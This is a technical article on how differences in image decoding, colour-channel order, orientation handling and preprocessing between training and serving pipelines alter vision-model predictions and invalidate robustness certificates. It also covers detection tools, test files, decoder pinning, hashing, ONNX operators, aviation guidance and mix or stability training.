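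Changing the decoder barely affected object detection and segmentation. Detectors draw boxes around objects and are scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. The five detectors in *SysNoise* lost 0.01 or 0.02 points on average when the decoder changed, and up to 0.36 after the YUV round trip. Three segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a street scene, lost at most 0.005 points with any decoder. *SysNoise* doesn't explain why classification was affected more. One possible reason is that the researchers trained the classifiers with DALI but the detection and segmentation networks with Pillow.

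*SysNoise* also reports much larger "combined" losses, such as 3.95 points for ResNet-50 as a classifier and 10.67 for a detector built on it. Those totals include the effects of resizing and of changes inside the network, such as lower numerical precision, so they don't measure the effect of decoding alone.

Even the losses in the decoder column may come partly from resizing. For ResNet-50, the average and largest losses across the replacement decoders are both 0.98 points, so Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg all did equally badly and only DALI differs. But the classifiers also learned from images that DALI had resized, and the paper does not specify whether DALI's resizing stayed in place when the decoder changed.

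### Which decoders differ?

*SysNoise* builds on a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues, which created the ImageNet-S test set. The two studies are not independent, since both report the same DALI accuracies for four MobileNetV2 networks. Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg gave accuracies within 0.04 points of one another in the earlier study's main comparison of 13 networks. DALI gave accuracies 0.7 to 2.0 points higher.

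In Wang and colleagues' DALI figures, the gap falls from about 2.0 points for the smallest MobileNetV2 to 1.0 for the largest, the same trend as in *SysNoise*. They conclude that a network's size has no clear relationship with its sensitivity to the decoder, but they left DALI out of the averages behind that conclusion, and the other three decoders hardly differ.

Pillow and OpenCV agree closely, although Li and colleagues published a picture of the differences between the two, concentrated at edges. They also list slightly different colour-conversion constants for the two packages, such as 1.402 and 1.403 for the red channel. This difference in constants can change red by at most 0.13 of a level before rounding, so it would rarely affect a classifier's answer.

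A second experiment by Wang and colleagues, which *SysNoise* reprints, gives a different picture of FFmpeg. They trained one ResNet-50 with each of three decoders and tested each network with all three:

| Trained with | Tested with Pillow | Tested with OpenCV | Tested with FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 76.43% | 76.43% | 75.31% |
| OpenCV | 76.51% | 76.51% | 75.37% |
| FFmpeg | 75.73% | 75.66% | 76.32% |

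Pillow and OpenCV are interchangeable here, but switching from either to FFmpeg lowers performance by about 1.1 points. The network trained with FFmpeg does best with FFmpeg, so the drop comes from the mismatch rather than poor image quality.

The 1.1-point gap conflicts with the main comparison, in which FFmpeg and Pillow gave almost identical results. The paper doesn't discuss this conflict. FFmpeg can convert colours in more than one way, so the two experiments may have used different settings. Evidently, knowing only a package's name isn't enough to predict the effect of switching to it.

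This table gives results for the attack-resistant networks that Wang and colleagues tested, all versions of ResNet-50, with an ordinary one for comparison:

| Training radius | DALI | Average of the other three | Change when moving to DALI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 75.03% | 75.61% | −0.59 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.88% | 73.25% | +0.63 |
| 2/255 | 69.37% | 68.35% | +1.02 |
| 4/255 | 63.98% | 62.51% | +1.47 |
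| 8/255 | 54.85% | 53.12% | +1.74 |

The ordinary network was less accurate with DALI, but the attack-resistant networks were more accurate, and their gain grew with the training radius. Even a gain in accuracy means that some predictions changed, and the network trained for a radius of 8/255 gave a different answer on at least 1.74% of the images.

### The same files on five phones

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) ran the clearest test of decoding alone in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. Their app loaded a fixed set of JPEG photographs and classified them with MobileNetV2 on phones from Samsung, Huawei, Google, Sony and Xiaomi. The phones had five different processors.

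The Huawei and Xiaomi phones produced identical predictions and confidence scores. The other three phones also matched one another, but not the Huawei and Xiaomi phones. For 0.64% of the photographs, at least one phone's prediction was right and another's was wrong.

To find the cause, Cidon and colleagues computed a hash of each loaded image, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. The hashes split the phones into the same two groups, so the network was receiving different pixels. The disagreement disappeared when they repeated the test with PNG files, which is good evidence that JPEG decoding caused it rather than the processors' arithmetic. But the experiment used one network, five phones that are now old, and an unspecified number of photographs, so 0.64% is not a general rate.

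Differences between cameras had a much larger effect. In another experiment, Cidon and colleagues used five mounted phones to photograph the same pictures on a screen. Between 14% and 17% of the pictures produced both right and wrong answers across the phones, because the phones also differed in their lenses, image processing and compression.

### Why equal accuracy can hide changed answers

Cidon and colleagues call a prediction unstable if it is right in at least one environment and clearly wrong in at least one other. Instability is the share of images with unstable predictions. When a team moves from one pipeline to another, some images change from right to wrong ("lost") and others from wrong to right ("gained"). As shares of all the images,

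accuracy loss = lost − gained

instability = lost + gained.

If a new decoder breaks 300 answers in 10,000 and repairs another 300, the accuracy stays exactly the same, but the instability is 6%.

Cidon and colleagues measured accuracy and instability for photographs processed from raw camera data with two programs. Accuracy was 54.75% with ImageMagick and 49.96% with Adobe Photoshop, a difference of 4.79 points. Instability, the share of images classified correctly with only one of the two programs, was 14.11%, about three times the difference in accuracy. These figures imply that 9.45% of the images were classified correctly only with ImageMagick and 4.66% only with Photoshop.

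Overall accuracy was even more misleading for compression. The researchers saved the same photographs as JPEGs at quality settings of 100, 85 and 50, and accuracy was 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5% respectively. Yet 7.6% of the photographs were classified correctly at one setting and incorrectly at another. Saving a file at a lower quality discards detail, which is a bigger change than decoding one file in two ways, but in both cases newly correct predictions can offset newly incorrect ones in the accuracy figure.

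*SysNoise* and ImageNet-S report only accuracy, so they give only a rough idea of how many predictions changed. ResNet-50's drop from 76.39% to 75.41% means that at least 0.98% of its answers changed between right and wrong. In principle, the figure could be as high as 48.2%, if the network got every image right that it had got wrong with the other decoder. The true number is surely much closer to the lower limit. The Pillow-trained network's accuracy differed by 0.004 points between Pillow and OpenCV, or two images in 50,000, which could mean that two answers changed or that hundreds did and nearly cancelled out.

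Instability also misses changes from one wrong label to another. If a network calls a bus a lorry with one decoder and a tram with another, Cidon and colleagues do not count the image. A certificate often guarantees that the label won't change, whether or not it is right, so the matching statistic is the disagreement rate, the share of images for which f(P(b)) and f(Q(b)) differ. This rate is at least as large as the instability, which is at least as large as the change in accuracy. Louloudakis and colleagues counted disagreements this way for converted networks, but the decoder studies did not.

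### Swapped channels and sideways pictures

Mistakes in channel or axis order have much larger effects. Dakkak and colleagues ran six well-known networks on the full ImageNet validation set, with the correct channel order and with red and blue swapped. They also recorded top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the five with the highest scores.

| Network | Top-1, right order | Top-1, swapped | Top-5, right order | Top-5, swapped |
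|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78.41% | 67.44% | 94.07% | 88.44% |
| MobileNet 1.0 | 73.27% | 59.22% | 91.30% | 82.95% |
| ResNet-50 v1 | 77.38% | 63.21% | 93.58% | 85.65% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 77.15% | 63.35% | 93.43% | 85.95% |
| VGG-16 | 73.23% | 59.17% | 91.31% | 82.77% |
| VGG-19 | 74.15% | 60.41% | 91.77% | 83.57% |

With the colour channels swapped, the first ResNet-50 labelled about 7,100 fewer images correctly. It still labelled 63% correctly, which helps explain how a swap can go unnoticed in a quick check on a few pictures. Top-5 accuracy fell less, so the right label often stayed near the top of the list.

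In the same experiment, Dakkak and colleagues changed the order in which a program converts pixels to floating point and normalises them. They had found an image for which this changed the network's output, but no network's top-1 accuracy moved by more than 0.02 points over the whole validation set.

They left axis-order errors out of their results table because accuracy was very low, as they expected, and they don't give a figure. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would be right 0.1% of the time, and a network given a scrambled picture may not do much better. The published evidence of this error's effect on accuracy is therefore a remark and a single example image, though a larger test would be unlikely to contradict them.

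Qiu and colleagues tested similar faults on Android phones. They introduced one error at a time into a working image classifier, ran it on ImageNet, and compared its results with those of the correct version of the same network. Their networks included Inception-v3, DenseNet-121, a ResNet-50 and three generations of MobileNet.

| Fault | Loss in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Red and blue swapped | 7 to 19 points |
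| Values from 0 to 1 supplied instead of −1 to 1, or the reverse | Up to about 20 points |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 21 to 39 points |

Their range for swapped channels contains all six results from Dakkak and colleagues, which run from 11 to 14 points. The two teams used different software and hardware, so this agreement is more persuasive than the overlap between ImageNet-S and *SysNoise*. The rotation result is striking because developers had trained most of these networks on randomly altered images, including rotated and flipped ones. A serving pipeline that ignores a phone's orientation tag could cause a similar loss, but only on photographs whose tag specifies a quarter turn.

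Detectors again lost less accuracy than classifiers. The wrong channel order or number range lowered their mean average precision by up to 4 points. Qiu and colleagues report that the faults did not significantly affect a segmentation network's accuracy, although they did change the values inside the network. A system could therefore pass a segmentation test and still have a preprocessing fault that would make a classifier using the same code less accurate.

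### Small mismatches and large ones

A decoder mismatch can last much longer than a channel swap because it is harder to notice. Suppose a team checks a classifier with an expected accuracy of 76% on 1,000 photographs of its own. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000) ≈ 1.35 points.

A loss of 0.98 points would be too small to notice in that noise, but a loss of 14 points would be obvious. Based on the ResNet-50 results above, a channel swap that lasts a day reduces the number of correct predictions by about as much as a decoder mismatch that lasts two weeks.

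None of these studies counted how often each fault occurs in deployed systems. *SysNoise* rates the frequency of decoder differences as "very high" and that of colour-conversion differences as "high". Qiu and colleagues based their list of errors on conversations with engineers who ship products for phones and similar devices. Those conversations give reason to believe that all of these faults happen, but they don't show how many systems have a swapped channel.

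The overall loss in accuracy also depends on how many files a mismatch affects. An orientation error could lower accuracy by 30 points on sideways photographs and have no effect on the rest. If 17% of a service's uploads needed rotating, as in the researcher's collection described earlier, the average loss would be about 5 points.

### Tests on current models

Newer vision systems are often vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures instead of choosing a label from a fixed list. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers that a language model can use. No published study appears to have tested the effect of changing only the image decoder, or only the channel order, in a current vision-language model, though several recent studies come close.

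*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) tests models on questions about points marked in a picture. The researchers saved the pictures at several JPEG quality settings that people can hardly tell apart. On one benchmark, changing the setting considerably changed the ranking of the models and affected even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model. As in Cidon and colleagues' quality test, the files differed, so the result shows sensitivity to slight pixel changes but doesn't measure the effect of a decoder.

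Image encoders can also detect how a file was processed. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* describes a test in which a program labels a picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labelled collection. The test picture had the same JPEG compression as pictures with other labels, while pictures with the correct label had a different compression. This shifted some predictions towards the wrong labels. JPEG compression had a stronger effect than sharpening or resizing, and encoders trained on images without labels or captions were the least affected. The test is deliberately unfavourable, but a milder version of it could occur in a search service that mixes images from several sources.

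Newer evidence on orientation errors is more direct. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) measures the accuracy of CLIP-type models, which match pictures with text. A mid-sized model from 2023 or later, ViT-B/32 trained on the DataComp collection, scored 55.2% on pictures mirrored left to right and 32.2% on pictures flipped upside down. A larger and newer SigLIP 2 model scored 62.7% and 53.0%. Scale and better training seem to reduce the loss of accuracy but not eliminate it.

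Software updates can change the pixels that these models receive. In the forum thread *What means “using a slow image processor?*, a user running Google's Gemma 3 asked about a warning from Transformers, a library for running models. The warning stated that a faster image processor would become the default and cause "minor differences in outputs", but gave no measurement of them. The library's current documentation, Hugging Face's *Image Processor*, lists a torchvision-based processor as the default. Image processors also resize pictures, so any change in the answers would combine several causes.

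Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* that vision-language models typically keep the preprocessing from their original training to avoid losing accuracy. Their experiments vary the image resolution. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes checks for companies that host the Kimi models, including a benchmark of varied image questions to verify the preprocessing. A benchmark score should expose a fault as large as a channel swap, but it could easily miss a decoder change that alters one answer in 150.

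*Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) defines a "correctness-flip rate" to count changed answers directly between paired images that differ by one pixel in height or width. This is the same measure as Cidon and colleagues' instability for two environments. The paper concerns resizing, but the measure would work just as well for two decoders.

### An average and a single certified photograph

Someone who relies on a certificate wants to know whether the prediction for a particular photograph is safe. Under the coverage rule described earlier, it is safe if d is at most r, regardless of the average loss for other photographs.

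If d is larger than r, an average gives only a rough idea of the risk. Suppose a service has an overall disagreement rate of 0.64%, and half of its photographs have a radius large enough to cover the decoder difference. The predictions for those photographs can't change, so the rate among the other half must be 1.28%, twice the overall rate.

A photograph just outside its certified region is probably still safer than a typical uncertified one. Cidon and colleagues found that unstable predictions mostly had low confidence scores, while a large certified radius usually requires a clear winner among the labels. But they found a noticeable group of photographs that a network classified with very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another. No study has measured how often predictions change among certified images, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

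Averages are even less useful against an attacker, who can choose photographs for their effect. At a rate of 0.64%, an attacker with both decoders and a copy of the network would need to try about 156 ordinary photographs, on average, to find one that the network gets right with one decoder and wrong with the other. The attacker could then submit that file repeatedly, and it would fail every time.

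## How can a mismatch be found, prevented or absorbed?

The most direct way to find a mismatch is to send the same file through the reference and serving pipelines and compare the two tensors. Measuring accuracy is less reliable, since a change of decoder may lower it by less than one percentage point. Once a team knows what differs, it can remove the difference or train a network to tolerate it. The original certificate applies in full again if the difference is removed, but a retrained network needs new certificates.

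### Replaying the same file

ML-EXray, the debugging tool that Qiu and colleagues built for apps on phones, compares the pipelines in four steps:

1. The developer adds a logging call after the app's preprocessing code, so that the app saves the tensor it is about to give the network.
2. The app reads its pictures from a memory card instead of the camera, so that another computer can use the same files.
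3. A Python program runs the reference pipeline on those files and saves its tensors.
4. A short test function compares the two sets.

If the tensors differ, the test function can identify the fault by trying to undo it. In Qiu and colleagues' example, it reverses the colour channels of the served tensor and reports a channel-order error if the tensors then match. The tool also has built-in checks for orientation and number range.

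The example can miss faults that occur together. It uses a NumPy comparison that by default tolerates differences of only about one part in 100,000. If an app swaps red and blue and also uses a different JPEG decoder, the tensors don't match before or after the correction, so the function finishes without reporting anything. A safer version would measure the distance after each possible correction and report the smallest. Six channel orders and eight orientations give only 48 combinations to try. For the mild swap described earlier, the right correction would cut the Euclidean distance from about 28 to the 1.6 or so that the decoders typically cause, revealing both faults.

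ML-EXray also compares accuracy first and examines the tensors only if accuracy has dropped. That order suits a developer whose app performs badly, but it could miss a small decoder mismatch. A team that relies on certificates should compare the tensors even if accuracy has not dropped.

By Qiu and colleagues' count, the basic check takes 4 lines of code with the tool and 25 without it. On a Pixel 4 phone, logging raised the time per image from 128.2 to 129.6 milliseconds on the CPU and from 16.7 to 19.1 on the GPU. It used about 3.7 MB of extra memory and 0.41 KB of storage per image. Those logs can't have included whole input tensors, because a 224 by 224 colour image takes 147 KB even at one byte per value. A busy service would probably save tensors only for a random sample of its images. Recording the output of every layer, which helps to find faults inside the network, took much longer,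 from 14 seconds to more than 100, depending on the network.

The comparison is only as reliable as the reference pipeline. App developers often don't have the original code, and if they write their own version, they may repeat the mistake they are looking for. Qiu and colleagues therefore supply reference pipelines for widely used networks. For a certificate, however, the right reference is the code that produced the certified tensors, even if that code departs from the network's recommended preprocessing.

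### Seven test files

Small artificial image files are better than ordinary photographs for finding the cause of a mismatch because each can target one step, while a photograph may show only that two pipelines differ. A team should create these files once and keep the exact bytes, since another encoder might write different files. It should compare the pipelines' outputs immediately after decoding, before any resizing.

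The expected results below assume a reference pipeline that returns 8-bit RGB, uses the triangle filter, drops alpha, converts colours to sRGB and applies orientation tags. With a different reference pipeline, some of the results labelled faulty would be correct.

| File | Expected result | Faulty results |
|---|---|---|
| Pure red PNG | (255, 0, 0) everywhere | (0, 0, 255): red and blue swapped |
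| Black PNG, 6 pixels wide and 4 tall, with one coloured pixel in each corner | Red top left, green top right, blue bottom left, white bottom right | Green and blue in each other's corners, image 4 wide and 6 tall: height and width exchanged |
| 4:2:0 JPEG with the grey-to-red edge described earlier | Red values of 100, 128, 184, 212 across the edge | 100, 100, 212, 212: copying; 86, 125, 187, 226: DCT scaling |
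| 16-bit PNG, half white and half at a value of 1,000 | 255 and 4 | 255 and 3: lower 8 bits dropped; 65,535 and 1,000: no conversion to 8 bits |
| Red PNG with an alpha value of 128 | (255, 0, 0) | (128, 0, 0): blended over black; (255, 127, 127): blended over white |
| Display P3 photograph with a flat patch of (234, 51, 35) | (255, 0, 0) in the patch | (234, 51, 35): profile ignored |
| JPEG of the corner pattern with orientation tag 6 | Blue top left, red top right, white bottom left, green bottom right | Red top left: tag ignored |

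A single pixel from the red square can also test normalisation, because the correct result differs from the result of each possible red-blue swap. With the ImageNet constants, the correct result is (2.25, −2.04, −1.80). Swapping the pixel's red and blue values gives (−2.12, −2.04, 2.64), swapping the constants gives (2.64, −2.04, −2.12), and swapping both gives (−1.80, −2.04, 2.25).

The corner pattern needs to be non-square. In a square pattern, swapping height and width would swap the green and blue corners, and so would swapping the green and blue channels. If the network accepts only square images, an extra white pixel beside the red corner makes the two errors distinguishable.

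The same pattern also exposes code that reshapes the tensor instead of transposing it, an error that leaves the tensor's shape correct. The red channel should be 255 in two opposite corners, because one is red and the other is white. After a reshape, the second 255 appears in row 2, column 4, counting from zero.

The edge in the third file must fall in the middle of a colour block, where copying and DCT scaling differ. Saving the file at the highest quality keeps the values close to those in the table. A few levels of rounding error won't make one pattern look like another, since any two differ by at least 14 levels somewhere. This file is not a reliable test of the inverse DCT. A detailed grey photograph is better for that, since nearly all such images change when the inverse DCT does.

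The orientation file should be a JPEG, since software may have good reason to ignore the tag in a PNG. Each coloured corner should measure 16 by 16 pixels, to fill a whole compression block, and the test should read the colour at the centre of each corner. Debian's copy of the torchvision tests instead uses a 256 by 257 image of random pixels, with all eight valid tags, an invalid one and several blocks of damaged EXIF data.

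These files can't cover every way an image enters a system. A camera app may never open a JPEG, so its test has to start from a recorded camera buffer. If a service accepts progressive or four-component JPEGs, its test set should include one of each, because those files may go to a different decoder.

### How much difference should a test allow?

Torchvision's JPEG test accepts an average difference from Pillow of less than two levels. This limit is reasonable for a software library because it would catch the mild red-blue swap, which changes values by 13 levels on average, without failing over ordinary rounding. Debian's copy of the tests applies the same limit to differences between the GPU and CPU decoders.

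For a certificate, this limit is far too loose. Suppose two decoders differ only along the red edge, which runs the full height of a 256 by 256 image. In each row, two pixels change by 28 levels in red and 14 in green, so the average difference is

2 × (28 + 14) / (256 × 3) ≈ 0.11 levels.

The image passes easily, with an average change about one-eighteenth of the limit. But its largest change is 28 levels and its Euclidean distance is 2.78, so it lies outside the usual certified regions.

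The orientation tests in the same file are much stricter. They compare JPEG pixels from torchvision and Pillow without setting a tolerance, so PyTorch's comparison function requires the integer values to match exactly. This suggests exact agreement is a realistic goal when two packages use the same decoder library.

If exact agreement isn't possible, the test should measure the difference d in the certificate's own distance. To keep a certified radius of at least s around the served image, the coverage rule described earlier requires

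d ≤ r − s.

With r = 8/255 and s = 5/255, no value may differ by more than 3 levels.

If a team draws N photographs at random from its traffic and all of them pass this test, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/N of all its photographs would fail. With 3,000 photographs, that limit is 0.1%. The team can use it as the share p in the earlier bound on certified accuracy. The limit stops being valid if the traffic changes, and it gives no protection against an attacker who deliberately chooses a file that fails.

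### Pinning the decoder

A team can prevent many mismatches by running the same decoder build, with the same options, in both pipelines. A package name and version do not always identify the decoder build, since two builds of one package can contain different JPEG libraries. The speed benchmark by Iglovikov and Kosarevsky shows good record-keeping. It lists the versions of 13 Python packages and the version and build date of libjpeg-turbo, and it identifies the test data by a hash. Its analysis program checks the recorded package versions before producing results.

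Options need the same treatment, because defaults can differ between releases. In one version of its DALI documentation, NVIDIA gives the default share of work for the dedicated JPEG circuit as 90%, compared with the 65% described earlier. A program that leaves this option unset could send different images to the circuit after an update. The GPU and CPU may also round differently in the inverse DCT, even with NVIDIA's `jpeg_fancy_upsampling` option switched on.

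Pinning the decoder version works best on servers the team controls. On a phone, the team would have to include its own decoder in the app instead of using the system's. Even then, one library version can run different vector code on different processors, so the team should check the test files on every supported type of device.

Teams also have to update a pinned decoder eventually, because it processes untrusted files and needs security fixes. They should compare the old and new decoders' output pixels before releasing an update, then renew any certificates whose reference tensors have changed too much.

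### Hashes and lossless inputs

Storing a hash with each certificate allows an exact check. The verification team computes the hash from the certified image's pixels, and the serving program computes it again from its own pixels. If the hashes match, the pixels are almost certainly identical, and the certificate applies with its full radius as long as the later steps also match.

A hash comparison doesn't show how large a difference is, because one changed pixel and a completely scrambled picture both produce a new hash. Cidon and colleagues used MD5, which is good enough for finding accidental differences between phones. But an attacker can create two files with the same MD5 hash, so SHA-256 is safer for a certificate.

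The team should hash the 8-bit values, because harmless rounding differences would change a hash of the scaled values. Scaling and normalisation then need a separate check. The hash should include the array's shape and type, since the same bytes can represent different pictures under different shapes. The program should also write the values in a fixed axis order before hashing, because PyTorch's `channels_last` format would otherwise change the hash of an unchanged image.

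A new photograph has no stored hash to compare with, but the serving program can decode the test files each time it starts and exit if the hash of any decoded image has changed. This would catch many unplanned decoder updates, though it can't prove that the decoders agree on every other file.

Another option is to send the serving system decoded pixels or PNG files, as Cidon and colleagues did in their phone test, so that it doesn't have to decode JPEGs. These files are larger, however. When the researchers saved one set of photographs in several formats at default settings, the files averaged 1.54 MB as JPEG and 6.49 MB as PNG.

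If the original is a JPEG, the reference decoder should decode it once. If each phone converts its own JPEGs to PNG instead, the differences between phones are saved permanently in the files. A PNG can still contain an alpha channel or a colour profile, so these also need to be handled.

Starting from raw camera data removes more of the differences between phones, but not all of them. Cidon and colleagues converted raw photographs from an iPhone and a Samsung phone to PNG with the same software. Instability between the phones was on average only 11.5% lower than with their ordinary JPEGs. The cameras themselves still differed, and only two of the five phones could supply raw data.

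### Putting the details in the model file

A model file can record some of its input requirements, so that they don't depend on a separate document. In ONNX, the `Image.BitmapPixelFormat` entry specifies the channel order and bit depth, with values such as `Rgb8` and `Bgr8`. ONNX recommends that developers supply such information for image inputs but does not require it. The entry applies to every tensor in the model marked as an image, so it can't describe a network that takes RGB from one camera and BGR from another.

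Like the axis names described earlier, such a label helps only if other software reads it.

A stronger measure is to put the decoder inside the model file, so that the application supplies the compressed bytes and no longer builds the tensor itself. ONNX's *ImageDecoder*, an operator available since version 20 of the ONNX operator set, reads JPEG, PNG and several other formats. It fixes four properties of the result:

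- The axes are in height, width, channel order.
- The channels are in RGB order unless the model's developer selects BGR or greyscale.
- The values are 8-bit integers.
- When the decoder doubles the colour resolution of a JPEG, it uses weights of ¾ and ¼ and alternates the rounding of halves.

This rules out copying and DCT scaling, so the red edge should have the values 100, 128, 184, 212 in any correct implementation. But the formula covers only one direction, and a 4:2:0 image needs enlarging both horizontally and vertically. The definition doesn't specify whether to round between the two steps, so two implementations could still differ by one level.

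Decoded images can still differ because ONNX doesn't specify the inverse DCT's arithmetic, how to treat colour profiles or whether to apply orientation tags. It also has no rule for reducing 16-bit PNG values to the operator's 8-bit output. If the operator can't decode a file, it returns an empty array, which the model or the application has to handle.

A certificate still has to start from the decoded pixels, because a small region around compressed bytes would have no useful meaning. Changing a single byte of a JPEG can alter a large part of the picture or make the file unreadable. A verifier would therefore analyse the part of the model after `ImageDecoder`. That part can include the transposition to NCHW and the normalisation, so the application cannot get them wrong. The result still depends on the decoder in use returning the same pixels as the one that produced the reference tensor,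 or pixels close enough to them.

### What aviation guidance asks for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, already expects developers to specify and check preprocessing. Its guidance is in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which Waller dates to March 2024 in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Developers should document preprocessing requirements for both development and operations, so the guidance also covers the serving pipeline. They should also be able to trace data from its origin to its final use and show that they can reproduce each operation on it.

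A further EASA objective is for developers to identify differences between the hardware and software used for training and those used to verify the deployed model, and to assess their effects. EASA gives mathematical libraries and machine-learning frameworks as examples, and a JPEG library would also fit. Developers can skip this analysis if they verify all the model's properties on the target platform. Another objective is to run tests on the target platform, including some with the sensors connected. The tests with sensors could expose a wrong camera format that tests on stored files would miss.

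None of these objectives mentions image decoders, channel order or tensor layout. The paper calls for tolerances when comparing the outputs of the trained and deployed models, but not their input tensors. A system could therefore meet its output tolerance on every test image while some of its inputs lie outside their certified regions. EASA describes formal methods as a promising way to verify robustness, but notes that they are so far limited to local evaluations, which include certificates for the region around one image.

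SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a separate industry standard that defines the boundary more explicitly. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, and developers have to treat the whole as a single entity for assurance. Under this definition, the code that orders channels and axes belongs with the network. The status of a decoder built into a camera or graphics chip is less clear, because the presentation treats sensors and graphics processors separately, as supporting hardware.

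The standard is also limited to systems up to assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, and to networks that don't learn in operation. EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed Issue 03 of its own guidance until 12 August 2026.

### Training a network to tolerate differences

When a team can't control the decoder, it can train the network on images from several. *SysNoise* calls this mix training. At each training step, the program picks Pillow, OpenCV or FFmpeg at random to decode the images. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 this way and compared it with the three single-decoder networks described earlier. They measured the spread as the standard deviation of a network's accuracy across the three decoders, in percentage points:

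| Decoder in training | Average accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 76.06% | 0.65 |
| OpenCV | 76.13% | 0.66 |
| FFmpeg | 75.90% | 0.36 |
| All three, mixed | 76.49% | 0.07 |

Mix training, which trains one network on images from three decoders, reduced the spread in accuracy between them. The mixed network was 0.01 to 0.10 points more accurate with each decoder than the network trained on that decoder alone, though margins this small could be chance. Mix training is the most promising remedy in *SysNoise*, but it was tested only with the three decoders used in training, so there is no evidence that it helps with a fourth, such as DALI.

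Common methods of making networks more robust had mixed results in *SysNoise*. Training on artificially altered pictures reduced the decoder losses, but no single method helped with every kind of mismatch. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberate attacks, made the decoder losses worse in the main comparison. Elsewhere, *SysNoise* reports that adversarial training reduced a ResNet-50's spread from 1.07 to 0.42, but with a 19.2% drop in ordinary accuracy. The 1.07 doesn't match any of the spreads in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even if the reported figures are correct, the result is worse than that of mix training in both spread and accuracy.

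Test-time adaptation did the most harm. It adjusts a network during use, and the version tested in *SysNoise*, TENT, does so to make predictions more confident. With TENT, the average accuracy lost from a change of decoder rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points for ResNet-50 and from 0.18 to 7.32 for Swin-Tiny. *SysNoise* suggests that the differences between decoders are too small for the method to help. These losses may also include harm from TENT itself, since the paper lists the same starting accuracy with and without TENT and gives no separate result for TENT with the original decoder. A more basic problem for certified networks is that adaptation changes the function f, so an existing certificate no longer applies.

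Cidon and colleagues trained a network specifically to give similar results on pairs of similar images. Their method, stability training, adds a term to the usual training loss:

L = L₀ + α · Lₛ.

L₀ penalises wrong labels, and Lₛ penalises differences between the network's responses to two versions of a picture. The constant α balances the two. In the best variant, Lₛ was the Euclidean distance between the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. The two versions of each picture were photographs of the same object, one taken with a Samsung phone and the other with an iPhone.

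Ordinary training on the Samsung photographs left an instability of 7.22% between the two phones, and stability training reduced it to 3.91%. Most of that reduction was possible with few or no iPhone photographs. Instability was 4.22% with ten iPhone photographs per category, and 4.52% with none, when training used random changes to colour, brightness, contrast and JPEG quality and a different form of Lₛ. The 75% reduction reported in the abstract is probably measured from the untrained network, because the drop from 7.22% to 3.91% is only 46%.

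These results come from one network type, two phones and five object categories, mainly bottles and bags. The phones also had different cameras, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the method would work for decoder differences alone.

### Why better tolerance doesn't extend a certificate

Mix training and stability training improve average results over test images, but a certificate has to hold for every tensor in a region. A small Lₛ in training does not limit how much the network's outputs can differ for a new photograph, so a network that responds almost identically to thousands of training pairs can still change its answer on the next pair.

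Retraining also changes the weights, so a certificate for the original network f at P(b) doesn't apply to the retrained network, even if the retrained network is more accurate and more stable. The team has to run the verifier again, and the new certified radius may be larger or smaller.

Running both decoders on one photograph and getting the same label twice is not a proof either, because it establishes the network's answer only at the two points P(b) and Q(b), not at the points around them.

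A team that supports a few fixed decoders can certify the network separately around each decoder's output, as described earlier for a red-blue swap. With three decoders, each photograph needs three certificates, all for the same label, which takes up to three times as much work. Mix training may help, because the network must classify all three versions correctly before a verifier can certify them. But the guarantee comes from the certificates and covers only those three decoders, so a fourth would need another certificate for each photograph.
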